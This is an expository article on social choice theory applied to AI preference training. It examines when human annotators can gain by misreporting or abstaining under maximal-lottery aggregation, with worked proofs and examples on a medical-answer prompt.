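# Strategic misreporting and participation by annotators under maximal lotteries

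## How annotators' comparisons become a lottery, and what counts as a gain

Developers of language models routinely refine a model by showing people, called annotators, pairs of its responses to the same prompt and recording which response each person prefers. The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators disagree, and not only because of carelessness, so the developer needs a rule for turning conflicting comparisons into a single target for the model. Such a rule is in effect a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey recent work that studies it as one using social choice theory, the mathematical theory of collective decisions.

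An old worry in that theory is that a voter who knows the rule may do better by lying or by not voting at all. The same worry applies to annotators. One family of training methods, in its ideal form, computes the maximal lottery, a voting rule that uses chance. Because the outcome is random, it is not obvious what "doing better" means under this rule.

### Profiles, margins and cycles

The theory starts with one prompt and a handful of candidate responses. It assumes that each annotator ranks the responses from best to worst, without ties, and cares which one the trained model will give. Not every annotator does care (one paid by the item may not mind what the model does), but if none did, nobody would have a motive to misreport. The list of all annotators' rankings is called the profile. The theory assumes the full profile is available. As Halpern and colleagues point out, actual preference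 data cover only a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of evaluators, and the model has to generalize from there.

Suppose the prompt is a borderline medical question with three candidate responses: a full answer (a), a hedged answer (b) and a refusal (c). Five annotators rank them as follows.

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
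| 1 | c | a | b |

The annotator in the last row considers a half-answer worse than either alternative. The profile, but not the medical story, comes from *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of voting rules that use chance.

The majority margin of one response over another is the number of annotators who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. Three annotators here prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, so a beats b by 1. Likewise, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1, so the margins form a majority cycle. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response, and the cycle means that this example has none. Each annotator's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when one adds the rankings up. Whichever response a developer picks, there is another response that a majority of the annotators prefer.

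### The maximal lottery

For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, therefore treat training on comparisons as a function from profiles to distributions, which social choice theorists call a probabilistic voting rule. They argue that this rule should be the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras first described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn worked out in detail in 1984.

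Imagine a game in which two players each name a response, and the first player collects from the second the margin by which the first response beats the second one (or pays, if the margin is negative). It is rock–paper–scissors with unequal stakes. In a cycle no single choice is safe, so a sensible player mixes. A maximal lottery is a mixture p that does not lose on average against any other mixture q:

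Σ p(x) · q(y) · m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every lottery q,

where m(x, y) is the margin of x over y and the sum runs over all pairs of responses. This is the Nash equilibrium strategy of the game, meaning that neither player can improve by changing strategy alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. With an odd number of annotators and no ties in their rankings there is exactly one, as Brandt notes, and a linear program finds it quickly. When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery puts probability 1 on it, since every other mixture would lose to that response.

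For a cycle of three responses the lottery has a simple formula. Let a beat b by x, b beat c by y, and c beat a by z. It is enough to test p against opponents who always name the same response, because any other opponent is a mixture of those. Against an opponent who always names a, p wins z when it draws c and loses x when it draws b. The same reasoning for b and c gives three conditions:

- against a: z · p(c) ≥ x · p(b)
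- against b: x · p(a) ≥ y · p(c)
- against c: y · p(b) ≥ z · p(a)

The second condition says that p(a) is at least (y/x) · p(c). By the first, that is at least (y/z) · p(b), and by the third, that is at least p(a) again. A chain of inequalities that begins and ends with the same number has no slack in it, so all three conditions hold with equality. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

p(a) = y / (x + y + z), p(b) = z / (x + y + z), p(c) = x / (x + y + z).

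In the medical example x = 1, y = 3 and z = 1, so the model should give the full answer three times in five and each of the others one time in five. Oddly, a response's probability is proportional to the margin of the one contest it takes no part in. The full answer barely beats the hedged one and loses only to the refusal. It gets 3/5 because the hedged answer beats the refusal by a wide margin. An annotator who wants to raise or lower the probability of a therefore has reason to consider what to report about b and c.

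### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), trains a model toward this lottery. It compares two policies, which are distributions over the model's responses, and scores each by the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers its response to the other's. In the example, that probability is 3/5 for a against b, 4/5 for b against c and 3/5 for c against a. Doubling these numbers and subtracting 1 gives 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which are the margins divided by five. Rescaling a game's payoffs in this way does not change its equilibrium, so for a fixed prompt, a finite set of candidates and no regularization, the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this correspondence. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also states it, along with its counterpart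 for standard RLHF, where a Bradley–Terry reward model favours the response with the highest Borda score, or best average win rate.

In practice, developers regularize training with a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the trained policy moves away from a reference model. The penalized game still has a single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, a solution in which players choose better moves more often but don't always choose the best one. Its probabilities depend on the reference model as well as on the annotators. Theorems about maximal lotteries therefore describe the training target without the penalty, and they apply to a deployed model only to the extent that the penalty is weak.

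### Size of majority, or only its direction

Fishburn's definition is wider than the one above. It allows the designer to apply an increasing function to every margin before solving the game, provided that the function treats wins and losses symmetrically. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker compare the resulting versions in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. The two most important are the margin-based lottery (C2-ML in their notation), which uses the margins as they are, and the majority-only lottery (C1-ML), which replaces every positive margin by 1 and every negative one by −1, so that a majority of one counts as much as unanimity. On the medical profile, the first gives the responses probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the second gives each response 1/3. A steeper function has the opposite effect. For example, cubing the margins would raise the full answer's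 probability to 27/29. For some profiles, no response receives positive probability under both main versions.

Standard Nash learning corresponds to the margin-based version, because its payoffs record how many annotators prefer one response to another. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's verdict before fitting a reward model. Doing the same before Nash training would erase the sizes of the margins and make the majority-only lottery the target. This would matter considerably to an annotator thinking of lying. Reversing one comparison shifts one margin by 2. In a cycle of three responses, any such shift changes the margin-based lottery, but it changes the majority-only lottery only if it overturns a majority. Below, "maximal lottery" means the margin-based version unless stated otherwise.

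### What counts as a gain

Under a rule without chance, an annotator gains by lying if they prefer the winner after the lie to the winner after the truth. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if at least three responses can win, every such rule lets some annotator gain by lying in some profile, unless the rule is a dictatorship, where one fixed annotator's favourite always wins.

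Lotteries looked like a way to keep annotators from gaining by misreporting. Gibbard's 1977 theorem ruled out most of that possibility, but Brandt and Lederer (2024) stress in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* that the theorem depends on a demanding standard for when a lie fails to bring a gain. An annotator's ranking of responses does not determine how they rank lotteries over those responses. Suppose an annotator ranks a above b above c and can have either b for certain or an equal chance of all three. With this same ranking, they would prefer b for certain if b is nearly as good as a, but the gamble if b is hardly better than c.

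Averages are a sensible way for an annotator who cares about a deployed model's behaviour to judge a lottery over answers. The model draws again each time a user sends the prompt, so the annotator is in effect choosing a mix of answers. The case for averages is weaker in a single election, where voters experience only one result. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) observe in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that a risk-averse voter may reject a lottery that will run only once, even though its average is attractive, and that frequent repetition weakens this reason for rejecting it.

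The most cautious notion is the sure gain, which the literature calls stochastic dominance (SD). A change from lottery q to lottery p is a sure gain if p is at least as likely as q to return a response at least as good as any given one, and strictly more likely for at least one such threshold. For the ranking a, b, c this comes to two checks: p(a) must not be below q(a), and p(a) + p(b) must not be below q(a) + q(b), with at least one of them strictly higher. To see why utilities then drop out, let u be any utility function that fits the ranking and rewrite the expected utility of p as

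u(c) + [u(b) − u(c)] · [p(a) + p(b)] + [u(a) − u(b)] · p(a).

Both differences in utility are positive, so raising either of the two probabilities without lowering the other raises expected utility, whatever the size of the differences. If either probability falls, some utility function consistent with the ranking makes the corresponding difference large enough that expected utility falls too. A sure gain is therefore exactly a change that raises expected utility under every utility function consistent with the ranking.

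Most pairs of lotteries are not comparable in this sense, but the notion still gives a reason to prefer margins to bare majorities. Brandl and colleagues construct a profile with nine alternatives and five voters in which the majority relation is so symmetrical that the majority-only lottery gives each alternative probability 1/9. Yet all five voters surely gain if the probability on three of the alternatives moves to three others, because every voter ranks each of the first three directly below one of the other three. No such improvement on the margin-based lottery is ever possible, and it is the only version in Fishburn's family with that guarantee.

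A second notion, the pairwise-comparison (PC) gain, makes every pair of lotteries comparable. Suppose we draw one response from p and, independently, one from q. The change from q to p is a PC gain if p's draw is more likely to be the better of the two than the worse. Preferring PC gains can be read as minimizing the chance of regret. The notion ignores how much better one response is than another, and it can rank lotteries inconsistently. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give the example of a voter who ranks a above b above c above d. A coin flip between a and d ties with b for certain, and also ties with a coin flip between b and c, but b for certain beats the coin flip between b and c. No utility function produces this pattern, so a PC gain does not mean a gain in some typical annotator's expected utility.

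The remaining notion is a gain for one particular utility function, which assigns a number to each response. A move between lotteries is a gain if it raises the average. The three notions can give different answers about whether a move from lottery q to lottery p is a gain, as in an example that Brandl and colleagues use to separate the first two. An annotator ranks the full answer a over the hedged answer b, and b over the refusal c. Lottery q gives b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3, while lottery p gives a and c with probability 1/2 each.

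Neither the move from q to p nor its reverse is a sure gain, because the move raises the chance of a from 0 to 1/2 but lowers the chance of getting at least b from 2/3 to 1/2. The move is a PC gain because p is more likely than q to give the better answer in side-by-side draws. p does so whenever it returns a, which has probability 1/2, while q does so only when it returns b and p returns c, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Both return c the other 1/6 of the time. Whether the move raises expected utility depends on the utility of b. If a has utility 1, b has utility t and c has utility 0, the expected utility is 1/2 under p and 2t/3 under q, so the move raises it when t is below 3/4 and lowers it when t is above 3/4. An annotator who finds the hedged answer almost as good as the full one, say t = 0.9, would drop from 0.6 to 0.5 by accepting this PC gain.

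Every sure gain is also a PC gain and, by definition, a gain for every utility function that fits the ranking.

### Strategyproofness and participation

A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, and the strength of this property depends on what counts as a gain. Strong strategyproofness, the version in Gibbard's 1977 theorem, requires that no lie raises the liar's expected utility under any utility function that fits their true ranking. Weak strategyproofness requires only that no lie raises it under every such function. If SD cannot compare the lottery a lie produces with the truthful one, the lie is a successful manipulation under the strong version but not the weak one. PC-strategyproofness lies between them, and it has no separate strong and weak forms because PC compares every pair of lotteries.

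Brandt fairly objects that the strong version may condemn a rule because of a contrived utility function that hardly anybody has. But an annotator who is thinking of lying knows their own utilities and can usually compare the two lotteries, although an analyst who sees only rankings cannot. A rule that is only weakly strategyproof may therefore leave that annotator with a good reason to lie. It rules out only lies that would benefit anyone with the same ranking, whatever their utilities.

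Papers use "SD-strategyproofness" for both versions, so the name can mislead readers. Felix Brandt is an author of every work in this table, so the difference does not come from rival schools.

| Work | No lie pays for any utility function | No lie pays for every utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | strong SD-strategyproofness | SD-strategyproofness |
| Brandt and colleagues | SD-strategyproofness | weak SD-strategyproofness |
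| Brandt and Lederer | strong strategyproofness | weak strategyproofness |

Brandl and colleagues follow the usage in the first row, so when they say that a rule "violates SD-strategyproofness", they mean that some lie benefits the liar whatever the liar's utilities are. This is a stronger claim than under the usage in the second row, where it may mean only that some lie benefits a voter with suitable utilities. For groups, Brandt calls a rule group-strategyproof if no set of voters can misreport together and all be strictly better off, again relative to a chosen notion of gain.

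Participation requires that an annotator never gains by abstaining. It compares the lottery when the annotator reports truthfully with the lottery the other annotators would produce alone. Like the property for misreporting, it has a strong form (no gain for any utility function), a weak form (no sure gain) and a PC form in between. A strict variant requires that taking part leaves the annotator strictly better off whenever an improvement is possible. A rule can satisfy the property for misreporting and fail participation, or the reverse, because lying replaces a ranking in the profile while abstaining removes it.

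## When one response beats all others: a lone liar and a coalition

If a Condorcet winner exists and everyone reports truthfully, the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. Rémi Peyre argued in a popular French article in 2013 that a lone liar cannot make a PC gain by changing this result. Hoang (2017) turned Peyre's sketch into a proof for the majority-only lottery in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*. Brandl and colleagues state the result for every version in Fishburn's family but omit the proof for lack of space. The proof for the margin-based lottery takes only a few lines.

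### Why a lone liar has no PC gain

Let x be the Condorcet winner, so x leads every rival by at least one vote. Suppose one annotator lies. Let B be the set of responses they truly rank above x, and W the set they truly rank below x.

The annotator's truthful ranking already counts against x in every contest with a response in B. No lie can lower x's margin in these contests, so x still leads each of those responses by at least 1. In a contest with a response in W, the truthful ranking counts for x. Reversing it lowers x's margin by 2, so x may then trail a response in W, but by at most 1.

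Now let p be the lottery that the false reports produce. By definition it does not lose on average to any opponent, and one possible opponent always names x. So x's average lead over a draw from p cannot be positive. But that average lead is at least 1 · p(B) − 1 · p(W), and therefore

p(B) ≤ p(W).

Moving from x for certain to p is a PC gain only if p(B) is greater than p(W), so the liar makes no PC gain. The argument also holds for Fishburn's other versions, because his functions leave margins of 1 and −1 unchanged and never reduce a larger lead below 1.

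For most electorates the theorem adds little, because a lone liar could bring in a response they prefer to x only if x leads some rival by exactly one vote. If the number of annotators is odd and x leads every rival by 3 or more, x remains the Condorcet winner after a single lie, and the outcome doesn't change. If the number is even, every margin is even too, so x leads by at least 2 and one lie can at worst produce a tie. The same calculation then gives p(B) = 0, so the liar cannot bring in any response they prefer to x.

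A lone annotator also cannot obtain a PC gain by lying to create a Condorcet winner when the truthful reports have none, as Brandt and colleagues note. The proof reverses the one above. If x leads every other response by at least 1 in the false reports, then in the truthful reports it still leads every response in W by at least 1 and trails no response in B by more than 1. The truthful lottery must then give B at least as much probability as W, so replacing that lottery with x is not a PC gain.

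### What a lone liar can still win

A lie that brings no PC gain can still raise the liar's expected utility. An example uses the medical question again, with a full answer (a), a hedged answer (b) and a refusal (c), but with a different set of five annotators.

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 2 | c | b | a |
| 1 | b | a | c |

The hedged answer (b) beats both other responses by three votes to two. Suppose one of the two annotators in the first row buries it by ranking it below the refusal (c), which they consider worse. Then c beats b by three to two, b still beats a, and a still beats c. All three margins are 1, so the lottery gives each response probability 1/3.

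In PC terms the lie leaves the liar no better or worse off, because it gives them one chance in three of something better than b and one chance in three of something worse. But it may raise their expected utility substantially. If a is worth 1 to them, b is worth t and c is worth 0, the lie changes their expected utility from t to (1 + t)/3, which is an improvement whenever t is below 1/2. For example, an annotator who values b, the hedged answer, at 0.2 doubles their expected utility to 0.4.

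The theorem puts some limit on such lies. Since p(B) is never larger than p(W), a lone annotator can gain by lying only if the responses in B are better than x by more, on average, than the responses in W are worse. With three responses, this rules out a gain for any annotator who places the winner at or above the midpoint between their best and worst. It doesn't rule out a gain for an annotator who finds the winner barely better than the worst response, and that annotator is presumably the most tempted to lie.

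Hoang defends the PC standard by arguing that it is roughly neutral about risk, and that real voters may be more cautious and so less willing to give up a certain winner for a gamble. This argument is fair for a single election but weaker for a model that answers the same prompt many times.

Switching to another rule that always selects Condorcet winners would not remove the problem. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) assumes that all voters assign the same utilities by rank, for example 3 to their first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Whatever those utilities are, every rule that selects Condorcet winners lets some voter raise their expected utility by lying in some profile. The theorem requires at least four alternatives and at least five voters, and it leaves the cases of six and eight voters open. It does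 not establish that the vulnerable profile itself has a Condorcet winner. For PC gains, Brandt and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for four or more alternatives and any odd number of voters from five up. Under maximal lotteries, a lone voter can make a PC gain only in profiles without a Condorcet winner.

### How large a coalition has to be

Annotators may also coordinate. The proof for one liar extends to a coalition by a direct calculation, which is not taken from the literature.

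Suppose x leads every rival by at least k votes and s annotators lie together. For any rival y, let g be the number of them who truly prefer y to x, and h the number who truly prefer x to y, so that g + h = s. Only the h annotators who prefer x can reduce x's lead over y by lying, each by at most 2, so x still leads y by at least k − 2h after the lie. If s is no larger than k, that lead is at least s − 2h, which equals g − h.

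As before, x's average lead over a draw from the new lottery p cannot be positive. Replacing each lead by the smaller number g − h and collecting the terms member by member gives

Σ [p(responses the member ranks above x) − p(responses the member ranks below x)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the coalition. A bracket is positive exactly when that member has a PC gain. Numbers that add up to zero or less cannot all be positive, so a coalition of at most k members cannot give every member a PC gain. If one member has a PC gain, another has a PC loss.

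To see what the bound means at a larger scale, let 450 annotators rank a, b, c, another 450 rank c, b, a, and 100 rank b, a, c. The hedged answer b beats each rival by 550 votes to 450, so k is 100. Let s members of the first group bury b by reporting a, c, b. Once s exceeds 50 the reports form a cycle, and the formula for three responses gives

p(a) = (2s − 100)/(2s + 100), p(b) = p(c) = 100/(2s + 100).

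With utilities of 1, t and 0 for a, b and c, the lie pays when t is below 1 − 50/s.

| Liars | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | The lie pays if b is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | 0 | 1 | 0 | (no effect) |
| 60 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 450 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The first PC gain appears at 101 liars, one more than the bound covers, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Gains in expected utility have no such threshold. Sixty liars are enough to benefit those who assign very low utility to the hedged answer, and each additional liar widens the range of annotators who benefit from the scheme.

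The 450 annotators who favour refusal can counter the scheme by ranking b first. Then b has 550 first places and wins whatever the other camp reports. But they would have to anticipate the scheme and misreport their own preferences too.

### Why no coalition can be sure of gaining

No coalition can give all its members a sure gain. When the truthful outcome is x for certain, a sure gain requires a new lottery with no probability on anything the member ranks below x. For every member to gain this way, the lottery can contain only x and responses that all members prefer to x. The members' truthful rankings already place those responses above x, so misreporting cannot reduce x's lead over them. Since x still beats each of them, any lottery that puts any probability on them loses to x on average. The outcome must therefore still be x for certain.

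A coalition also cannot profit by replacing the certain winner x with another certain winner y. To overturn x's majority over y, the coalition needs a member who truly prefers x to y, and that member loses from the change under any utility function. A profitable lie therefore has to create a majority cycle.

*Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) examines how far this protection extends. If only profiles with a Condorcet winner are allowed, before and after any lie, the rule that selects that winner is group-strategyproof in the strong sense. With an odd number of voters, every strongly strategyproof rule on these profiles that lets each alternative win for certain in some profile is a mixture of this rule and dictatorships. If the set is enlarged to include profiles without a Condorcet winner, and the larger set satisfies a mild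 connectedness condition, the only such rules are random dictatorships, which draw one voter with fixed probabilities and return that voter's favourite. A developer who collects rankings from annotators cannot forbid reports that form a cycle, so the larger set is the relevant one.

### A coalition whose members want different things

The liars in the medical examples all have the same ranking. A coalition can also succeed when its members agree on little except that x is not very good. Five annotators rank four responses as follows.

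| Annotator | Truthful ranking | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y, z, x, w | y, z, w, x |
| 2 | z, w, x, y | z, w, y, x |
| 3 | w, y, x, z | w, y, z, x |
| 4 | x, y, z, w | x, y, z, w |
| 5 | x, w, z, y | x, w, z, y |

Under the truthful rankings, x beats each of the others by three votes to two. The first three annotators then move x to last place. Now x loses to each of the others by three votes to two. Among the others, y beats z, z beats w and w beats y, all by one vote. The lottery now gives x probability 0 and y, z and w probability 1/3 each.

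Each of the three liars ranks two of these responses above x and one below it. Each therefore has a two-in-three chance of a response they prefer to x and a one-in-three chance of the response they rank last, which is a PC gain but not a sure gain. The bound allows this because x led by only one vote and the coalition has three members.

Whether the gamble raises a liar's expected utility depends on how much they value x. Suppose a liar values their favourite at 1, their second choice at v, x at t and their last choice at 0. The lie raises their expected utility when (1 + v)/3 is greater than t. Since v is larger than t, this always holds if t is 1/2 or less, and since v is below 1, it never holds if t is 2/3 or more. For t between 1/2 and 2/3, v must exceed 3t − 1. For example, an annotator who values x at 0.6 gains by joining only if they value their second choice at more than 0.8.

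Any two of the three liars would be enough to produce the same lottery, but a pact between two is unstable. Suppose only annotators 2 and 3 lie. If annotator 3 goes back to the truth, the lottery becomes 1/3 each on w, y and x. This replaces annotator 3's last choice, z, with x, so annotator 3 is sure to gain by breaking the agreement. A third liar removes this incentive, because no single member can then change the outcome by returning to the truth.

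### No rule stops every coalition

Hoang proves that no rule can both select Condorcet winners and prevent coalitions from succeeding, where success means a PC gain for every member. The proof needs only seven voters and uses the fact that a rule must treat a false report the same way as an identical true one. Suppose the reports are these.

| Number of voters | Reported ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z, w |
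| 1 | z, x, y, w |
| 1 | x, w, y, z |
| 2 | y, w, z, x |
| 2 | z, w, x, y |

There is no Condorcet winner, and the rule returns some lottery p. Each of the following assumptions about who lied is consistent with the reports and restricts p.

- The two voters in the last row truly rank z, w, y, x. Then y was the Condorcet winner. For the lie not to pay, p(z) + p(w) must be at most p(x).
- The voter in the third row truly ranks x, w, z, y. Then z was the Condorcet winner, and p(x) + p(w) must be at most p(y).
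- The two voters in the fourth row truly rank y, x, w, z. Then x was the Condorcet winner, and p(y) must be at most p(w) + p(z).

Together, these conditions require p(w) + p(x) ≤ p(y) ≤ p(w) + p(z) ≤ p(x). Since the chain begins with p(w) + p(x) and ends with p(x), p(w) is zero and the other three probabilities are 1/3 each. But the first two voters may truly rank x, y, w, z and z, x, w, y. Then w is the Condorcet winner under the true rankings, and by lying together the two voters replace it with the lottery on x, y and z, which gives each of them a 2/3 chance of something they prefer to w. So no choice of p prevents all four lies.

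The majority-only lottery gives x, y and z probability 1/3 each and fails only in the last story. The margin-based lottery gives x probability 1/7 and y and z 3/7 each, and it also fails in the first story, where the two liars have the same ranking.

### Like-minded groups and one-dimensional preferences

That difference between the two lotteries is systematic. Hoang's version of the theorem at the start of this section is stronger than the one for a lone liar, because it lets all voters with the same ranking lie together. Margin-based lotteries do not resist such groups, though a reader could easily conclude that they do, because Brandl and colleagues treat Hoang's property as equivalent to their own, which concerns one liar. Under the majority-only rule, an overturned contest counts as −1 whether x loses it by one vote or by 800, so the inequality p(B) ≤ p(W) holds for a group of any size.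 Under the margin-based rule, a larger group makes x lose more heavily, and the lottery can then put more probability on B than on W, as in the rows of the table with 200 and 450 liars.

Hoang's second result on groups has the same limitation. It applies to preferences that are single-peaked or single-crossing. Preferences are single-peaked if the responses can be placed on a line so that each annotator likes responses less the further they are from the annotator's favourite in either direction. Preferences over answers to a medical question might be single-peaked, with the answers running from the fullest to a flat refusal. Preferences are single-crossing if the annotators can be ordered so that, for any two responses, support switches from one to the other at most once along the order. In both cases the median annotator's favourite is a Condorcet winner, and Hoang proves that no coalition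 can then give all its members a PC gain under the majority-only lottery.

Hoang's theorem is notable because it restricts only the true preferences, so liars can report anything. Older rules for this setting, such as Hervé Moulin's median rule of 1980, require an official ordering of the alternatives and forbid ballots that contradict it.

In the accepted manuscript, one step of the single-peaked proof reverses Hoang's lemma about which majorities liars can overturn, but the theorem is correct and has a short proof. Members on opposite sides of the winner x cannot both have a PC gain, because each needs the lottery to put more probability on their own side of x than on the other. So all the liars are on one side, and the sets of responses they prefer to x are nested. Every liar prefers the responses in the smallest set to x, so the coalition cannot overturn x's majority over any of them.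 The argument for a lone liar therefore applies to the member with that set, who has no PC gain.

Hoang's example of a manipulable rule also illustrates that the last step fails with margins. Fifteen voters have single-peaked and single-crossing preferences. In the medical setting, seven would rank the answers a, b, c; three b, a, c; three b, c, a; and two c, b, a. The hedged answer b is the Condorcet winner. The first seven bury it by reporting a, c, b, which creates a cycle where b beats a by 1, a beats c by 5 and c beats b by 3.

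Hoang targets the Schulze method, a deterministic rule that discards the weakest majorities until a winner emerges. It discards b's one-vote majority over a and elects a, as the liars wanted. The margin-based lottery gives probability 1/3 to a, 5/9 to b and 1/9 to c. The liars gain less than under Schulze, but this is still a PC gain, and it raises their expected utility if b is worth less than 3/4. The majority-only lottery gives each response probability 1/3, which is not a PC gain and raises their expected utility only if b is worth less than 1/2.

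A developer who reduces each pair's labels to the majority's choice before Nash training would therefore make it harder for a like-minded bloc to profit from burying a Condorcet winner. The drawback, described earlier, is that the majority-only lottery can return a result that every annotator would surely gain by changing. Reducing the labels also doesn't stop the five-annotator coalition, because all the margins there are 1 after the lie and both lotteries give each response a probability of one third.

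## When majorities form a cycle: how one lie moves the lottery

When the majorities form a cycle, a single annotator may have a lie that brings a sure gain, as in the first medical example. No lie can do this when one response beats all the others. In the example, two annotators rank the full answer (a) above the hedged answer (b) above the refusal (c), two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. The margins are 1 for a over b, 3 for b over c and 1 for c over a, so the lottery picks a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each.

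### One lie among five annotators

The two annotators who rank b, c, a get a, the response they like least, with probability 3/5. Suppose one of them reports c, b, a instead. This cuts b's margin over c from 3 to 1 and leaves the other two margins at 1, so each response now has probability 1/3. Although the annotator ranked b lower, their chance of getting it has risen from 1/5 to 1/3. Their chance of avoiding a has also risen, from 2/5 to 2/3, so they gain in expectation however strongly they prefer one response to another.

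The reason is that b's large win over c raises the probability of a, the response that beats b, and doesn't help b. Once the lie cuts the margin of that win to 1, the lottery no longer has to draw a more often than c to avoid losing on average to an opponent who always names b. The probability taken from a is split equally between b and c, because the ratio of b's probability to c's depends only on the margins that the lie didn't change.

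An annotator who ranks b, c, a has five false rankings to choose from.

| Report | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | Result for the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (the truth) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | |
| c, b, a | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | sure gain |
| c, a, b | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | sure gain |
| b, a, c or a, b, c or a, c, b | 1 | 0 | 0 | sure loss |

Brandt and colleagues use the report c, a, b to illustrate a PC gain, though it also brings a sure gain. It reverses two comparisons, cutting b's lead over c to 1 and raising a's lead over b to 3, and the latter margin determines c's share. The two useful lies tie in PC terms, but which has the higher expected utility depends on how much the liar values c. If b is worth 1, c is worth t and a is worth 0, the report c, b, a yields (1 + t)/3 and the report c, a, b yields (1 + 3t)/5, so the milder lie (c, b, a) is better when t is below 1/2.

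The two annotators who rank b, c, a could easily undermine each other by both lying. If both report c, b, a, then c beats b by three votes to two, becomes the Condorcet winner and is the only response the model gives. Each then gets a utility of t, compared with (1 + t)/3 if only one had lied and (1 + t)/5 if neither had. An annotator who values the refusal at less than 1/4 is therefore worse off than under honest reporting. To avoid this, the two would have to agree on which of them lies.

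Nobody else in this profile has a sure gain from misreporting, but some annotators benefit if they value their second choice highly enough. An annotator who ranks a, b, c can make b the certain winner by reporting b, a, c, and benefits if b is worth more than 3/4 to them on the same scale. The annotator who ranks c, a, b can make a the certain winner in the same way, and benefits if a is worth more than 1/2.

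### Which comparison to falsify

In a cycle of three responses, each response's share grows with the margin between the other two. An annotator therefore wants a close contest between their top two responses, because a wider margin there raises the share of their last choice. They want a lopsided contest between their bottom two, because a wider margin there raises the share of their favourite. In any such cycle, an honest ranking shifts exactly one of these two margins against the annotator's interests.

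Suppose again that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The rankings that follow this cycle are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Annotators with these rankings add to the majority for their first choice over their second, and they gain by swapping the two. The gain is sure only if that majority still holds after the swap, which requires a margin of at least 3. In the medical example only b's margin over c is that large, so only the annotators who rank b, c, a have a sure gain.

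The other three rankings run against the cycle. An annotator who ranks a, c, b reduces b's lead over c, and the lottery is more likely to pick a when that lead is larger. Reporting a, b, c instead raises the lead by 2, which makes a more likely and both other responses less likely. This lie needs no minimum margin, because it strengthens a majority that already exists. It is also hard to notice, because the annotator still ranks their true favourite first.

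In a large electorate the margins of a cycle are usually well above 3, and then every annotator has some lie that brings a sure gain. But they have to know which way the cycle runs. If a beats c, c beats b and b beats a, each of these lies raises the probability of the annotator's last choice or lowers that of their favourite, which is a sure loss.

A further limit holds for any number of responses. Suppose the only change in the reports is that c's margin over b rises by some amount d. Let p be the old lottery and p′ the new one. On the old margins p does not lose to p′, so p′ does not beat p. On the new margins p′ does not lose to p. Only the contest between b and c differs between these two calculations, and it adds

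d · [p′(c) · p(b) − p′(b) · p(c)],

which therefore cannot be negative. If both responses had positive probability to begin with, c's probability must grow by at least as large a factor as b's. Demoting a favourite below a rival can make the favourite more likely, as it does in the medical example, but it can never improve the favourite's odds relative to that rival.

### From five annotators to 5,000

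One annotator in five is a fifth of the electorate, so the example exaggerates what a single person can do in a large data set. Multiply every group by 1,000. Now 2,000 annotators rank a, b, c, another 2,000 rank b, c, a, and 1,000 rank c, a, b. The margins are 1,000, 3,000 and 1,000, and the lottery is the same as before. Let s of the annotators who rank b, c, a form a bloc and reverse only their comparison of b and c. The lead of b over c falls to 3,000 − 2s, and as long as it stays positive,

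p(a) = (3,000 − 2s)/(5,000 − 2s), p(b) = p(c) = 1,000/(5,000 − 2s).

The figures in the next table are worked out from this formula and do not come from the literature.

| Liars | Share of all annotators | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6000 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.5998 | 0.2001 | 0.2001 |
| 500 | 10% | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
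| 1,499 | just under 30% | 0.0010 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |
| 1,501 | just over 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single liar removes about 16 full answers from every 100,000 that the model gives. Reporting c, a, b instead would move more probability, 0.0004 from a to c. Even that gain is worth less to the liar than 1/2,500 of the difference in value between their best and worst responses. The gain is still certain, so an annotator with no scruples and nothing else to lose would take it. An annotator who faces even a slight risk of being caught, or who is unsure of the cycle's direction, has little reason to lie.

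When a bloc lies, every liar raises the probability of b, whereas in the earlier example with 1,000 annotators and a Condorcet winner, the first 49 liars achieved nothing. Each liar here also adds more than the one before. Near the 30% mark, one more liar raises the probability of b about six times as much as the first liar did. Every member of the bloc is sure to gain from each additional liar up to 1,499, when the model almost never gives the answer they like least.

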